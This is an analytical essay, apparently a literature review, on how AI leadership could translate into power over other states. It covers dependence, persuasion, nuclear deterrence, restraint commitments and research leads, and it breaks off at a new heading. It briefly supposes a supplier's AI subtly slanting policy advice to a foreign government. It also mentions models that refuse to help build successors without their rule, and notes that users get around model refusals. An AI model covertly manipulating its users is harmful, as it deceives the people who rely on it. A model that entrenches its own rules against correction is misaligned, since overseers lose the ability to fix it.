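*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and proposes measuring it partly by the share of the nation's computing power that is its own. The paper compares AI with air power. A country that buys combat aircraft it cannot build will always rely on a foreign partner, and one that uses another country's airfields may lose access to them. An AI service could leave its buyer more exposed than this comparison suggests, because a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw or alter it at any time, whereas a delivered aircraft is in the buyer's possession.

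The power to alter a model could be more useful than the power to withdraw it, because a government threatened with losing access knows it is under pressure. Suppose a foreign ministry asks a rival's AI to set out its options in a border dispute, and the system consistently makes compromise look a little more attractive than it is. Each memo is reasonable and the officials decide freely, but over the years policy drifts towards what the rival wants. The views of citizens who ask the same system about the dispute drift the same way. The rival has not used or threatened force, and the government feels no pressure that would give it a reason to look for another supplier.

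How far this could go depends on how persuasive AI can become. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, quotes a prediction of systems that would take any conclusion and any audience and return the most convincing arguments. He expected milder change, in which persuasion tools would improve gradually, defences would improve too, and people's collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He called this speculation, and he wrote it before chatbots were widely used and before most experiments on AI persuasion. He was also writing about how well a society reasons, not about one state's hold over another. A modest shift in opinion might decide a close election in the rival's favour, but persuading a country to disband its army would take a much larger shift.

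*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems depend on human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour needs those citizens to be productive. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have much less reason to represent them. The change the paper describes would not require anyone to be persuaded of anything in particular.

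Nobody has to plan this outcome. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that lets faster machines decide, and companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence policy and public opinion. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks, and growth may hide the loss.

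In their account, humanity as a whole loses influence to AI systems, and no state wins. Applying the argument to rivalry between states requires assuming that one state controls the AI that another's economy depends on. The dependent government would then draw most of its revenue from businesses that a foreign power could close, and might care more about pleasing that power than pleasing its own voters. Competition would push countries into this dependence, because one that refused the best foreign systems would fall behind neighbours that bought them.

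This version works only if the leading state keeps control of its AI, which Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. If they are right, the leader could lose influence over its own economy just as its customers lose influence over theirs, and the customers' dependence would then not give it dominance.

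*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is harder to defend when a rival state benefits. A government may be slow to notice that its citizens matter less, but it employs people to watch for foreign influence and can stop buying from the rival.

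### How using leverage weakens it

The main theoretical objection to control through dependence is that using it gives the victim a reason to escape. Farrell and Newman expect states that suffer this kind of pressure, or fear it, to withdraw from the network, build alternatives or look for hubs of their own to use in return. They mention China's drive to make its own chips after the United States moved to cut off the Chinese company ZTE. A dominant state's allies may be a greater danger to it than its enemies. They put up with its control because they gain from the network, and they are better placed to build a substitute.

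Clayton and colleagues show that countries can begin to escape dependence before anyone applies pressure. In their simplest model, each country foresees that the dominant state will exploit its dependence, so it subsidises a domestic alternative and restricts the foreign service until nobody in the country uses it. This leaves every country poorer than it would be with neither coercion nor defences against it. In practice, escape need not be so expensive, because a small alternative supplier removes much of a near-monopolist's power.

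The dominant state has two ways to slow this down. It can sell so cheaply that foreign competitors never reach a useful size, which Clayton and colleagues suggest as a motive for China's subsidies to its manufacturing exporters. A leader in AI could do the same by offering its best models below cost. The dominant state can also credibly limit its own coercion, which in the model leaves it with more power because other countries stay in its network. An AI leader might gain influence by promising not to exploit its customers, if they believed it would keep that promise once they had no other supplier.

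Neither dependence nor persuasion helps much if the leader wants a vital concession. Cheap models and modest demands keep customers dependent, but demanding that a country change its government or give up territory would show every other customer how the leader could exploit their dependence. Covert persuasion would not alert them unless someone discovered it. A suspicious ministry could ask a second model the same question and compare the answers, so even a weaker alternative would offer some protection against slanted advice. A leader that wanted a vital concession would probably have to save its leverage for a single demand, and the rival would give in only if it could not find or build a substitute before the damage became unbearable.

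## The view that no peaceful lead can master a nuclear-armed state

A rival with nuclear weapons can threaten the leader's cities instead of giving in or finding another supplier. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not take this option away. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he concludes that a state able to destroy some of an opponent's cities will remain dangerous to invade, and hard to coerce on vital matters, even without AGI of its own.

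### From a wrestling match to an auction

Before 1945, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict its worst harm on the enemy's population. Fearon follows Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, in thinking that the end of this requirement matters more than the size of the explosions. The requirement ended only for states with a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. These states keep missiles on submarines, in hardened silos or on lorries that move between hiding places, so that some will survive.

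Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match. Size, strength and skill decided the outcome, and the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. Conflict between states with second-strike forces is more like an auction in which the bids are risks. A side that is losing a conventional war over something it values highly can still put its missiles on alert or even fire one, and each step makes all-out nuclear war more likely. The other side must then accept the extra danger or back down. How much each side cares about the prize therefore matters at least as much as how strong it is.

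Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Fearon argues that without nuclear weapons it would be almost helpless against a determined major power, unless another major power protected it. Its weapons allow it to deter an invasion on its own, because Kim Jong Un cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it stop North Korea's weapons programme.

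North Korea is an imperfect example because its nuclear weapons may not be the only thing protecting it. Fearon notes that Seoul is close enough to the border for a conventional barrage to devastate it, and the regime survived for half a century after the Korean War before it tested a nuclear weapon. Russia may be a better case. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage on the issues Russia cares about most.

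### What no intelligence could do

Fearon complains that debates about AGI tend to turn into Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Someone proposes a defence, and someone else imagines an AI that defeats it. He tries to avoid this by asking what even the most advanced intelligence could not do.

An AI could not predict a random choice, such as a general's line of attack decided by a private coin toss, at least until the order goes out. Many other predictions fail because the necessary information is unavailable. Fearon doubts that any AI could predict whether a particular war will occur in a given year, since the answer depends on too many small interactions that nobody can observe.

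Some operations also can't be practiced in advance. An AI could learn to run a national air traffic system from data on millions of flights, but nobody has ever tried to destroy another country's entire nuclear force. An AI could simulate such an attack, but its owners would have no good way to tell whether the simulation was accurate.

The last limit is that even if an AI could design a superb drone swarm, people must still build the factories, retrain the officers and settle thousands of small disputes between organisations with different goals.

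These limits differ in strength. A submarine captain can defeat prediction by choosing a route at random, but that doesn't hide the submarine from a sensor able to detect it. Reorganising people would be less difficult if robots ran the factories, and the difficulty slows the defender as well as the leader. The lack of rehearsal is harder to overcome, because even a leader that practised on its own submarines would be guessing about its rival's.

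### What the nuclear threat protects

Fearon's main conclusion is that neither new weapons nor greater wealth will let a state take territory or control a government *through military action*, which a no-attack commitment already rules out. For his argument to apply to the permitted routes, he must also show that nuclear weapons protect a state from peaceful pressure.

He says that they do when the stakes are high enough, since a state can answer any coercive threat with nuclear risk. Suppose the leader says it will withdraw the AI that runs its rival's hospitals and power stations unless the rival changes its government. The rival could threaten to risk nuclear war in response, and the threat is believable if the regime expects to fall anyway. The same threat is much less believable against a price rise or a refusal to sell next year's model, and the leader can choose measures of that size.

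History offers some support for Fearon. Winter-Levy notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still cannot make it do much. He calls the record of sanctions, cyber operations and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed, at best. But North Korea buys almost nothing from the United States, so Washington has little to cut off. A country that depended on American AI would be a much harder test of Fearon's argument.

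A government whose share of world output is falling has no good occasion to use its nuclear threat. In the earlier example of two blocs growing apart, the leading bloc did nothing in any single year that was worth a nuclear war. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that the Soviet Union collapsed without a military defeat, partly because it could not afford an arms race with a richer opponent. This precedent shows that a nuclear arsenal cannot save a regime from failing at home, but not that a richer state can take control. The United States did not direct the collapse, and Russia kept its weapons and its own foreign policy.

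Allies are harder to protect than home territory, because a nuclear power must convince others that it would risk its own cities for someone else's. Fearon accepts that a better-armed state might take marginal territory even from a nuclear opponent. A state with a peaceful lead in AI could win over the rival's allies without taking anything, by offering them cheaper and better AI until they preferred to side with it. The rival could hardly threaten nuclear war because its allies had changed AI suppliers.

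Claims in space raise a similar difficulty. A state might well consider it vital not to be permanently excluded from the solar energy in Forethought's argument, but the exclusion would happen gradually, with each new solar collector.

Fearon does worry about AGI's effect on citizens' beliefs. He expects it to help states, small groups and individuals run better influence campaigns, a danger he calls mass subversion. He thinks the likely result is more distrust and division, which would leave a society less able to act together. There would be no real defence against an AI that could quickly persuade huge majorities to adopt any view its owner chose, but he considers this fanciful.

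Much weaker persuasion could still damage a deterrent, because deterrence depends on how much risk a government will run. If officials gradually came to think that a disputed island was not worth a crisis, they would risk less over it, even with every missile still in place.

### Inventions that attack nobody

A research lead might also let a state eliminate its rival's second-strike capability. Putting satellites in orbit, placing sensors in the high seas and building a missile shield are not attacks, so the leading state could keep its promise not to attack while inventing ways to find its rival's submarines and stop its missiles.

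In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that deterrence has lasted because overcoming it is too expensive, though physically possible. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Laser satellites might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop missiles that survived a first strike. The United States is already working on several of these systems and plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

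His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to cancel it. If a missile costs $1 million, the defender loses the spending race with interceptors that cost $10 million each but wins it with interceptors that cost $100,000. Pimpale thinks AI could cause such a reversal by doing most of the engineering and paperwork that make military hardware expensive.

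His own numbers make the reversal look difficult. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but lowering the interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. At the two launch companies he examines, research, development and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production.

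One interceptor per missile is also optimistic. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile just after launch, because most would be over the wrong part of the planet. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost more than $160 million. A leader with vastly more output than its rival might still pay that, so the economic route could make the research route more dangerous.

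### Whether a rival could keep its second strike

Fearon argues that a state could get around a perfect missile shield by delivering nuclear weapons without missiles. It could smuggle in small nuclear devices and hide them in advance, much as traffickers move huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders. It could also release underwater drones near a port. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences after the United States left the treaty that limited them. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal.

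A smuggled bomb gets past any shield, but its owner has less control over it than over a missile at home, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent. Hiding a bomb in another state's city is also far closer to an attack than building a shield is, so the weaker state might be the one to break a no-attack commitment. Weapons in the sea or in domestic lakes avoid this last problem.

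Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a different argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), about the search for hidden weapons. Lin (2025) sets out its two main steps in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. First, sensor data may be faulty or planted by the enemy, and deciding which data to trust requires a theory that cannot come from the data. Second, combining the data has high computational complexity, so the computing needed can grow much faster than the amount of information. More sensors rule out some false pictures of the battlefield, but they may also make the true one take far too long to compute.

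Lin admires the book but notes two limits to its argument. The complexity result applies to the worst case, and real searches may be easier. An approximate answer may also take far less computing than an exact one. Winter-Levy also leaves open the possibility that an extremely advanced AI could solve the problem.

Approximate answers are less useful for a disarming strike than for an ordinary battle, because the attacker has to find nearly every weapon. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker is equally likely to find and destroy each one.

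| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A shield that stops nine missiles in ten would raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 37 to 90 per cent, if the attacker destroys each launcher with 99 per cent reliability and each surviving launcher fires one missile. But Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The same shield would let about 20 of them through. The table also treats each miss as independent. A single decoy design that always fooled the software would make the real odds much worse, and the attacker could not discover this beforehand.

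The rival could also take countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or playing recordings of submarines underwater. Lin adds that the rival knows its own forces best, so it can test countermeasures on them while the attacker has to guess.

Speed is the main weakness in this reply. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI compressed decades of research into a few years, a rival's forces might be out of date before it could replace them. A milder case is the period Winter-Levy describes between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the American navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and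 had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. A rival could see a huge satellite network going up, but it might not notice better software that found its launchers in pictures the leader already had.

Geist's argument from complexity gives the leader reason to doubt that a disarming strike would work, though it does not prove that such a strike will always fail. Decoys and unusual means of delivery protect the rival better if it has time to prepare them. Even after very rapid research, the leader could not fully test a strike. This should still deter it, since it would be risking its cities on an estimate.

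The leader's doubts may not reassure the rival. Horowitz (2026) judges that nuclear-armed states with less confidence in their second strikes are more likely to adopt AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. If the leader did acquire a workable disarming strike, only its promise would protect the rival from defeat. The leader would then have reached a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense by permitted means, though any rival that gave way would do so out of fear of force.

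### States with no nuclear weapons

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats the nuclear powers separately. China would probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could strengthen its weapons during the time they give it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly suggests that dominating a competitor with slightly weaker AI may be impossible, and that the leader might need to be many levels of capability ahead. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little AI, so its economy and conventional forces might become obsolete while its missiles remained. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads for a shield to stop, and most of them depend more on foreign suppliers, as North Korea does on China, which has a hold over its trade in coal and food.

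Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument does not directly cover the other 184 members of the United Nations. He expects AI to make ordinary armed forces more effective against such states, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. A no-attack commitment would be worth more to them than to a nuclear power, since they cannot deter such an attack themselves, but they would have no nuclear threat to make in response to economic pressure. Some have a nuclear-armed ally, but that helps little if they also depend on that ally's AI.

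A leader could therefore gain control over the vital decisions of most governments while a few nuclear-armed states held out. Some of the unprotected states might try to acquire nuclear weapons themselves, and Fearon thinks AGI could make this easier.

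## The view that a promise to spare rivals is enough

A government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent can strike before the leader in AI pulls ahead, or trust the leader to leave it alone. Patell and Guest ask what would make that trust reasonable. They argue that restraint, their term for a commitment not to threaten other states' survival, deserves comparison with other ways to avoid a war over AI, but they don't argue that it is the best one.

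### Survival as the thing worth a war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would make war between great powers more likely. It assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If survival is a rival's only reason to fight, as the second assumption suggests, a leader could remove that reason by convincingly promising to spare the rival, and go on growing.

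Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes this case. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone will more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could still accept this if the leader shared the new wealth and guaranteed that it would not use its advantage to destroy their independence. He writes that this would be a very attractive prospect compared with risking a nuclear war.

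The leader would give up only the ability to dominate others, and would lower the risk of a war that could ruin it even if it won. Patell and Guest cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a nuclear war.

The rival does not have to be certain that the leader will keep its word. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival chooses between starting a war now and waiting. War costs it c. If it waits and the leader tramples it, it loses a larger amount, V_B. If it waits and the leader leaves it alone, it loses nothing. A rival that expects betrayal with probability p therefore prefers to wait as long as

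p ≤ c / V_B

The rival can tolerate a 50 per cent chance of betrayal if betrayal would be twice as bad as war, but only a 10 per cent chance if it would be ten times as bad. A nuclear war would be so destructive that it may be nearly as bad as betrayal (c close to V_B), which helps the case for a promise.

Patell and Guest add that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against anybody. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. Without a promise, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. A promise that halved the last chance to 25 per cent would reduce this to one in sixteen. The promise may not need to last forever either, because the rival might expect to catch up.

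This reasoning assumes that the rival cares about little besides survival, but a promise to spare it does not protect its rank as a power. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that leaders might strike if falling behind could threaten "the survival of their state or its position as a leading power".

### Why an aggressive state can send the same signals

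A state's promise about how it will use future power is hard to believe because the state has more to gain from breaking it as its power grows, and because leaders and their intentions change. A state can make its promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost, according to when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects the amount.

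| Signal | Example | When the state pays | Would it restrain an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Money spent on mobilising troops | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | The upkeep of a military base abroad | Later, whatever it does | No |
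| Reducible cost | A deposit held by a third party | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Only if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from domination |

Sunk and installment costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive leader has more to gain from paying them than a restrained one does. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 50, and an aggressive leader would gain 200 from dominating its rivals. A restrained leader would spend up to 50 to prevent the war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 250, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 200. It would therefore match any payment a restrained leader would make, and the rival could not tell from the spending which kind of leader it faced.

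Tying hands can work because the leader is penalized only if it breaks its promise. In the same example, even an aggressive leader would keep a promise if it would lose more than 200 by breaking it. The rival could then rely on the promise even though it still could not tell whether the leader was aggressive.

A penalty that large is hard to find. The usual penalties are the anger of voters and other states. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained from it. Other states punish a state that breaks its word by refusing to deal with it later, but one with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly, since foreign audiences can almost always find some action or remark that fits their suspicions.

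Losing a deposit could hurt the leader more than a bad reputation would. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This works better than a deposit refunded on a fixed date, because an aggressive state could wait for the refund and then attack. A very powerful United States might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so while moving against its rival and before the host could react.

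The punishment could also be automatic. A switch might cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the Iran nuclear agreement, under which a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The power switch would not protect against economic pressure, because there would be no strike for the sensors to detect.

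Economic growth also weakens any fixed penalty. If the United States deposited assets worth a year's output, and its output then doubled every year, the deposit would be worth about 3 per cent of annual output after five years. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Without such an adjustment, a state could weaken the penalty for breaking its promise simply by growing, which the promise allows.

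A new government might value domination more than the one that made the promise. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting sovereignty and giving Congress a larger role in decisions to use force. Depending on its wording, a law that gave Congress this role might not cover a quick strike by machines. A 2014 bill, for example, defined significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week.

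Some measures meant to calm a rival could alarm it instead. New limits on secret AI weapons programmes, for instance, might lead the rival to think such weapons were close. Clark (2025) describes a related dilemma in *Import AI 430*. He reads RAND research as showing that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so it is not obvious that informing policymakers about AI makes the world safer.

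### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest's alternative to a penalty is a foreclosure guarantee, a measure that makes it difficult or impossible for the leader to trample anyone. One form is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Rivals would need to be sure that the limits were genuine, that nobody could fool the sensors, and that the leader did not have enough ordinary weapons to attack without the shields. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it has to detect only its own location, not who attacked first.

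A guarantee could also apply to the AI systems. Developers might remove dangerous abilities from a system or train it to refuse to use them. Many developers already train their models to follow specifications, which are documents that set out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. A model that followed such a rule would help its government with most tasks but refuse to help it violate that sovereignty. The rule would have some value even if the government could remove it, as long as removal required a public procedure.

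*Treaty-Following AI* similarly proposes that states deploy AI agents that obey instructions except where these would breach a chosen treaty. The parties would agree in advance on the text the agents must follow. If the agents followed it reliably, each government could rely less on intrusive monitoring of the other's orders. This would matter more as AI takes over the work of officials and soldiers. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that a state acts only through its agents, so an international agreement is worth little if those agents ignore the law.

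Patell and Guest see several obstacles to turning such rules into a guarantee:

- **Unreliable refusals.** Users often get models to do things that developers have tried to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also retrain it cheaply to stop refusing. Inspectors would therefore have to check both the original model and whether anyone had changed it.
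- **Undisclosed systems.** To rule out a hidden model in a secret data centre, rivals might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country.
- **Successor systems.** A model that respects sovereignty might help build one that does not. It could refuse to work on any successor without the same rule, but the rule would then have to survive many generations of models. Developers would also lose some of their ability to correct a model's aims, and a malicious government could use the same method to make bad rules permanent.
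- **Dual-use inventions.** A model might refuse to design a weapon but help with research that people later turn into one. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also block a great deal of useful science.

Dual-use inventions are the hardest problem for a no-attack commitment. A model could help design submarine-finding satellites while correctly following a rule against attack, so better training would not solve the problem. Sovereignty rules are useful evidence of a government's intentions, but they are much weaker than a guarantee.

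### Whether leaving growth open is a flaw

Patell and Guest mention the permitted routes only briefly, when they discuss what a leader would lose by breaking its promise. The leader would have to rule the world as a tyrant, and would give up the chance to use AI to "outgrow and out-innovate its adversaries" while keeping its good reputation. They see this loss as a reason to keep the promise, but doubt that it would be enough to make the promise believable.

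If the aim is to prevent war, the point of the promise is that it lets the leader keep growing. A leader would be reluctant to promise to stay small, but it might promise to spare its rivals if it could keep growing. The rivals would also benefit if the leader's AI helped to eradicate diseases. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to avoid war without restricting the pace of AI progress, but they rely on resilience and defences rather than promises.

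However, Patell and Guest's model assumes that a rival loses nothing when the leader peacefully outgrows it. Suppose instead that it loses an amount L because its influence shrinks and its allies drift away. It then prefers waiting to war only if

p ≤ (c − L) / (V_B − L)

The table shows what this does to the rival's tolerance if war would cost it 50 and betrayal would cost it 100.

| Loss from a peaceful lead | Highest chance of betrayal the rival would tolerate |
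|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 38% |
| 40 | 17% |
| 50 | 0% |

If a rival thinks losing peacefully would be as bad as war, even a perfectly reliable promise to spare it gives it no reason to wait. Few governments would consider slower growth that bad. Some might if they expected to permanently lose their place among the great powers, and leaders who expected to lose office as a result might see the loss as worse than their citizens would.

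How much a promise reassures a rival also depends on its wording. A promise of restraint would stop the leader from switching off a rival's hospitals to bring down its government, but a no-attack commitment might not, so it would reassure a country that relied on the leader's AI much less. A sovereignty rule for AI could fall between the two. Under it, a model might refuse to plan a foreign coup but still help its owner set prices that drive the rival's last AI company out of business.

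Growth also changes what happens if the leader breaks its promise. A rival with 40 per cent of the two states' combined output could still put up a serious fight, but a rival with 2 per cent could not, unless it had nuclear weapons that still worked. Leaving growth unrestricted is sensible while the rival can defend itself, but it becomes a flaw once the rival's survival depends only on the leader keeping its promise.

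AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states could not rely on a rival's promise to spare them. Russia, in its example, would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. Patell and Guest object that this kind of argument ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives promises a more modest role. He proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI development, but considers this only a baseline because they trust each other so little. He relies more on making society resilient and on not falling far behind. He thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so neither country will have a single moment when it can impose its will. If so, the leader could prove that it keeps its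 word while its rivals could still punish it for cheating. But this reassurance depends on the rivals staying fairly close, and a promise only to spare them does not ensure that they will.

### AI systems as enforcers of agreements

No world government exists to enforce agreements between states. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, standard theories of international relations treat the lack of reliable commitments as the main reason nations cannot avoid conflict indefinitely. *Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests that AI could make such commitments possible. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a declining state may fight a rising one because the rising state cannot commit to how it will behave in the future.

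Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. Under the essay's proposal, rival states would hand control of their weapons to AI systems that followed an agreed set of rules and enforced them on everyone. The states' own AI systems could work out the terms. The states might inspect each other's model weights, hold them in joint custody or train the enforcer together. Nobody could verify the result perfectly, since weights alone don't reveal how a model will behave, and one side might sabotage the joint system. According to the essay, states need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to war or defeat, and leaders would by then already trust AI to run much of their armed forces and economies.

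That answer deals only briefly with the need to check an AI system's aims. A no-attack commitment avoids this need, but giving an enforcer control of the world's weapons would restore it in its most dangerous form, because states could not easily take the weapons back if they had misjudged those aims.

If an enforcer worked, though, it would make peaceful growth much less threatening. A country with 2 per cent of output would be as safe from invasion as one with 40 per cent. The smaller country might still depend on a foreign supplier for its AI, or be open to foreign persuasion, unless the agreement also covered those things. The essay leaves open whether the parties would want to restrict cultural competition. It also warns that the terms would reflect who held power at the time, and that leaders with personally loyal AI systems could divide the world among themselves and make the arrangement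 permanent.

A state that is falling behind would therefore want to settle before its share of output and bargaining position declined further. If it could not get a settlement it trusted, the same decline would give it a reason to fight.

A reader commenting on *Freeing Thucydides* argued that as the stakes rise, states may find the risk of losing intolerable, and "the situation ends in fire". The reader asked why AI should improve cooperation faster than it increases the risk that one state takes everything. The essay acknowledges that rapid change makes commitments harder, but predicts that higher stakes will push states towards negotiation. Higher stakes could just as easily push them towards a first strike, and the essay gives little reason to think negotiation is more likely. It also acknowledges that states might take a long time to build and verify an enforcer, and that one of them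 could gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. Until an enforcer exists, the weaker states would have to rely on the leader's promise and on whatever weapons they still had.

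## Whether a research lead grows faster than it leaks

The weaker states would have to rely on a promise until they caught up, if they could. A state can out-invent a rival without breaking a promise not to attack it, but this gives it lasting power only if it makes discoveries faster than the rival can copy, steal or rediscover them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks a leader with a head start of some months could do this. Tom Davidson is less sure, because the AI that speeds up invention should also speed up copying.

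### Leaks that travel at human speed

Kokotajlo first made his argument in 2019 and restated it with a correction in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He supposes that since the industrial revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have taken over the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should have the same effect. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

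Nobody kept such a lead during the industrial revolution. Kokotajlo argues that this was because rivals had decades to learn from an entire economy, whereas an AI developer could keep its ideas inside one company and would need to do so for only a few years. Spies, talkative employees and reverse engineers work at human speed, and would still do so if research ran a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo made the same argument in reply to Davidson's essay on economic growth, adding that leaks might become rarer because hardly anyone would know valuable secrets once AI systems did the research.

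The historical evidence for this is mixed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still took four years longer to build its own. But much of that time went on building reactors and processing plants, which spying could not supply. Britain passed laws to stop its early industrial machinery from spreading, but they failed because entrepreneurs smuggled out designs and expertise.

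Suppose a rival needs nine months to copy a discovery. If the leader's research runs at ten times its normal speed, the leader makes 7.5 years of ordinary progress in those nine months, so the rival is always 7.5 ordinary years behind. Davidson objects that the rival would have AI too. The rival also starts with clues, such as a product to dismantle or a published result, and he sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying from clues. The gap then depends on both the leader's research speed and the rival's copying speed.

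| Leader's research speed | Rival's copying speed | Time to copy | Gap in years of ordinary research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | Normal | 9 months | 7.5 |
| 10 times normal | 3 times normal | 3 months | 2.5 |
| 10 times normal | 10 times normal | 27 days | 0.75 |
| 100 times normal | 10 times normal | 27 days | 7.5 |

If copying speeds up as much as research does, the rival is no further behind than it was before AI. Even the largest gap in the table is well short of Kokotajlo's 30 years. With a nine-month copying delay, the leader would have to do research at 40 times normal speed to get 30 years ahead.

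Kokotajlo and Davidson found that they had been imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo pictured one with only human engineers, or with AI so far behind that it hardly helped, while Davidson pictured one with AI nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson conceded that in a very fast explosion, a rival six months behind might in effect have a millionth of the leader's computing power, and that its AI might then copy too slowly to matter. He also pointed out that the rival might not need its own AI. If two American companies sold equally good systems, a German manufacturer could rent one and use it to copy American inventions. A company with no competitor would have good reason to forbid this.

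### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo later decided that his 2019 argument contained a serious mistake. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were a lead measured in time. Suppose a company keeps 300 ideas secret and its rivals find 100 ideas a year. The rivals need three years to catch up. If AI then lets them find 1,000 ideas a year, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secret ideas.

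He compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If every developer hoards everything, each car relies on its own engine, and the distance between them grows while the time between them stays the same. If most of the acceleration comes from public research, which acts like a wind pushing both cars equally, the time between them shrinks dramatically.

The correction weakens the case for a single company more than the case for a country, since most companies produce only a small part of the progress they rely on. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a rapid period would probably have enough to dominate. A commenter asked whether power depends on the gap in ideas rather than the gap in time, and Kokotajlo answered "maybe". The question is a good one because a rival only four months behind may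 still lack the one invention that matters.

### When AI improves its own software

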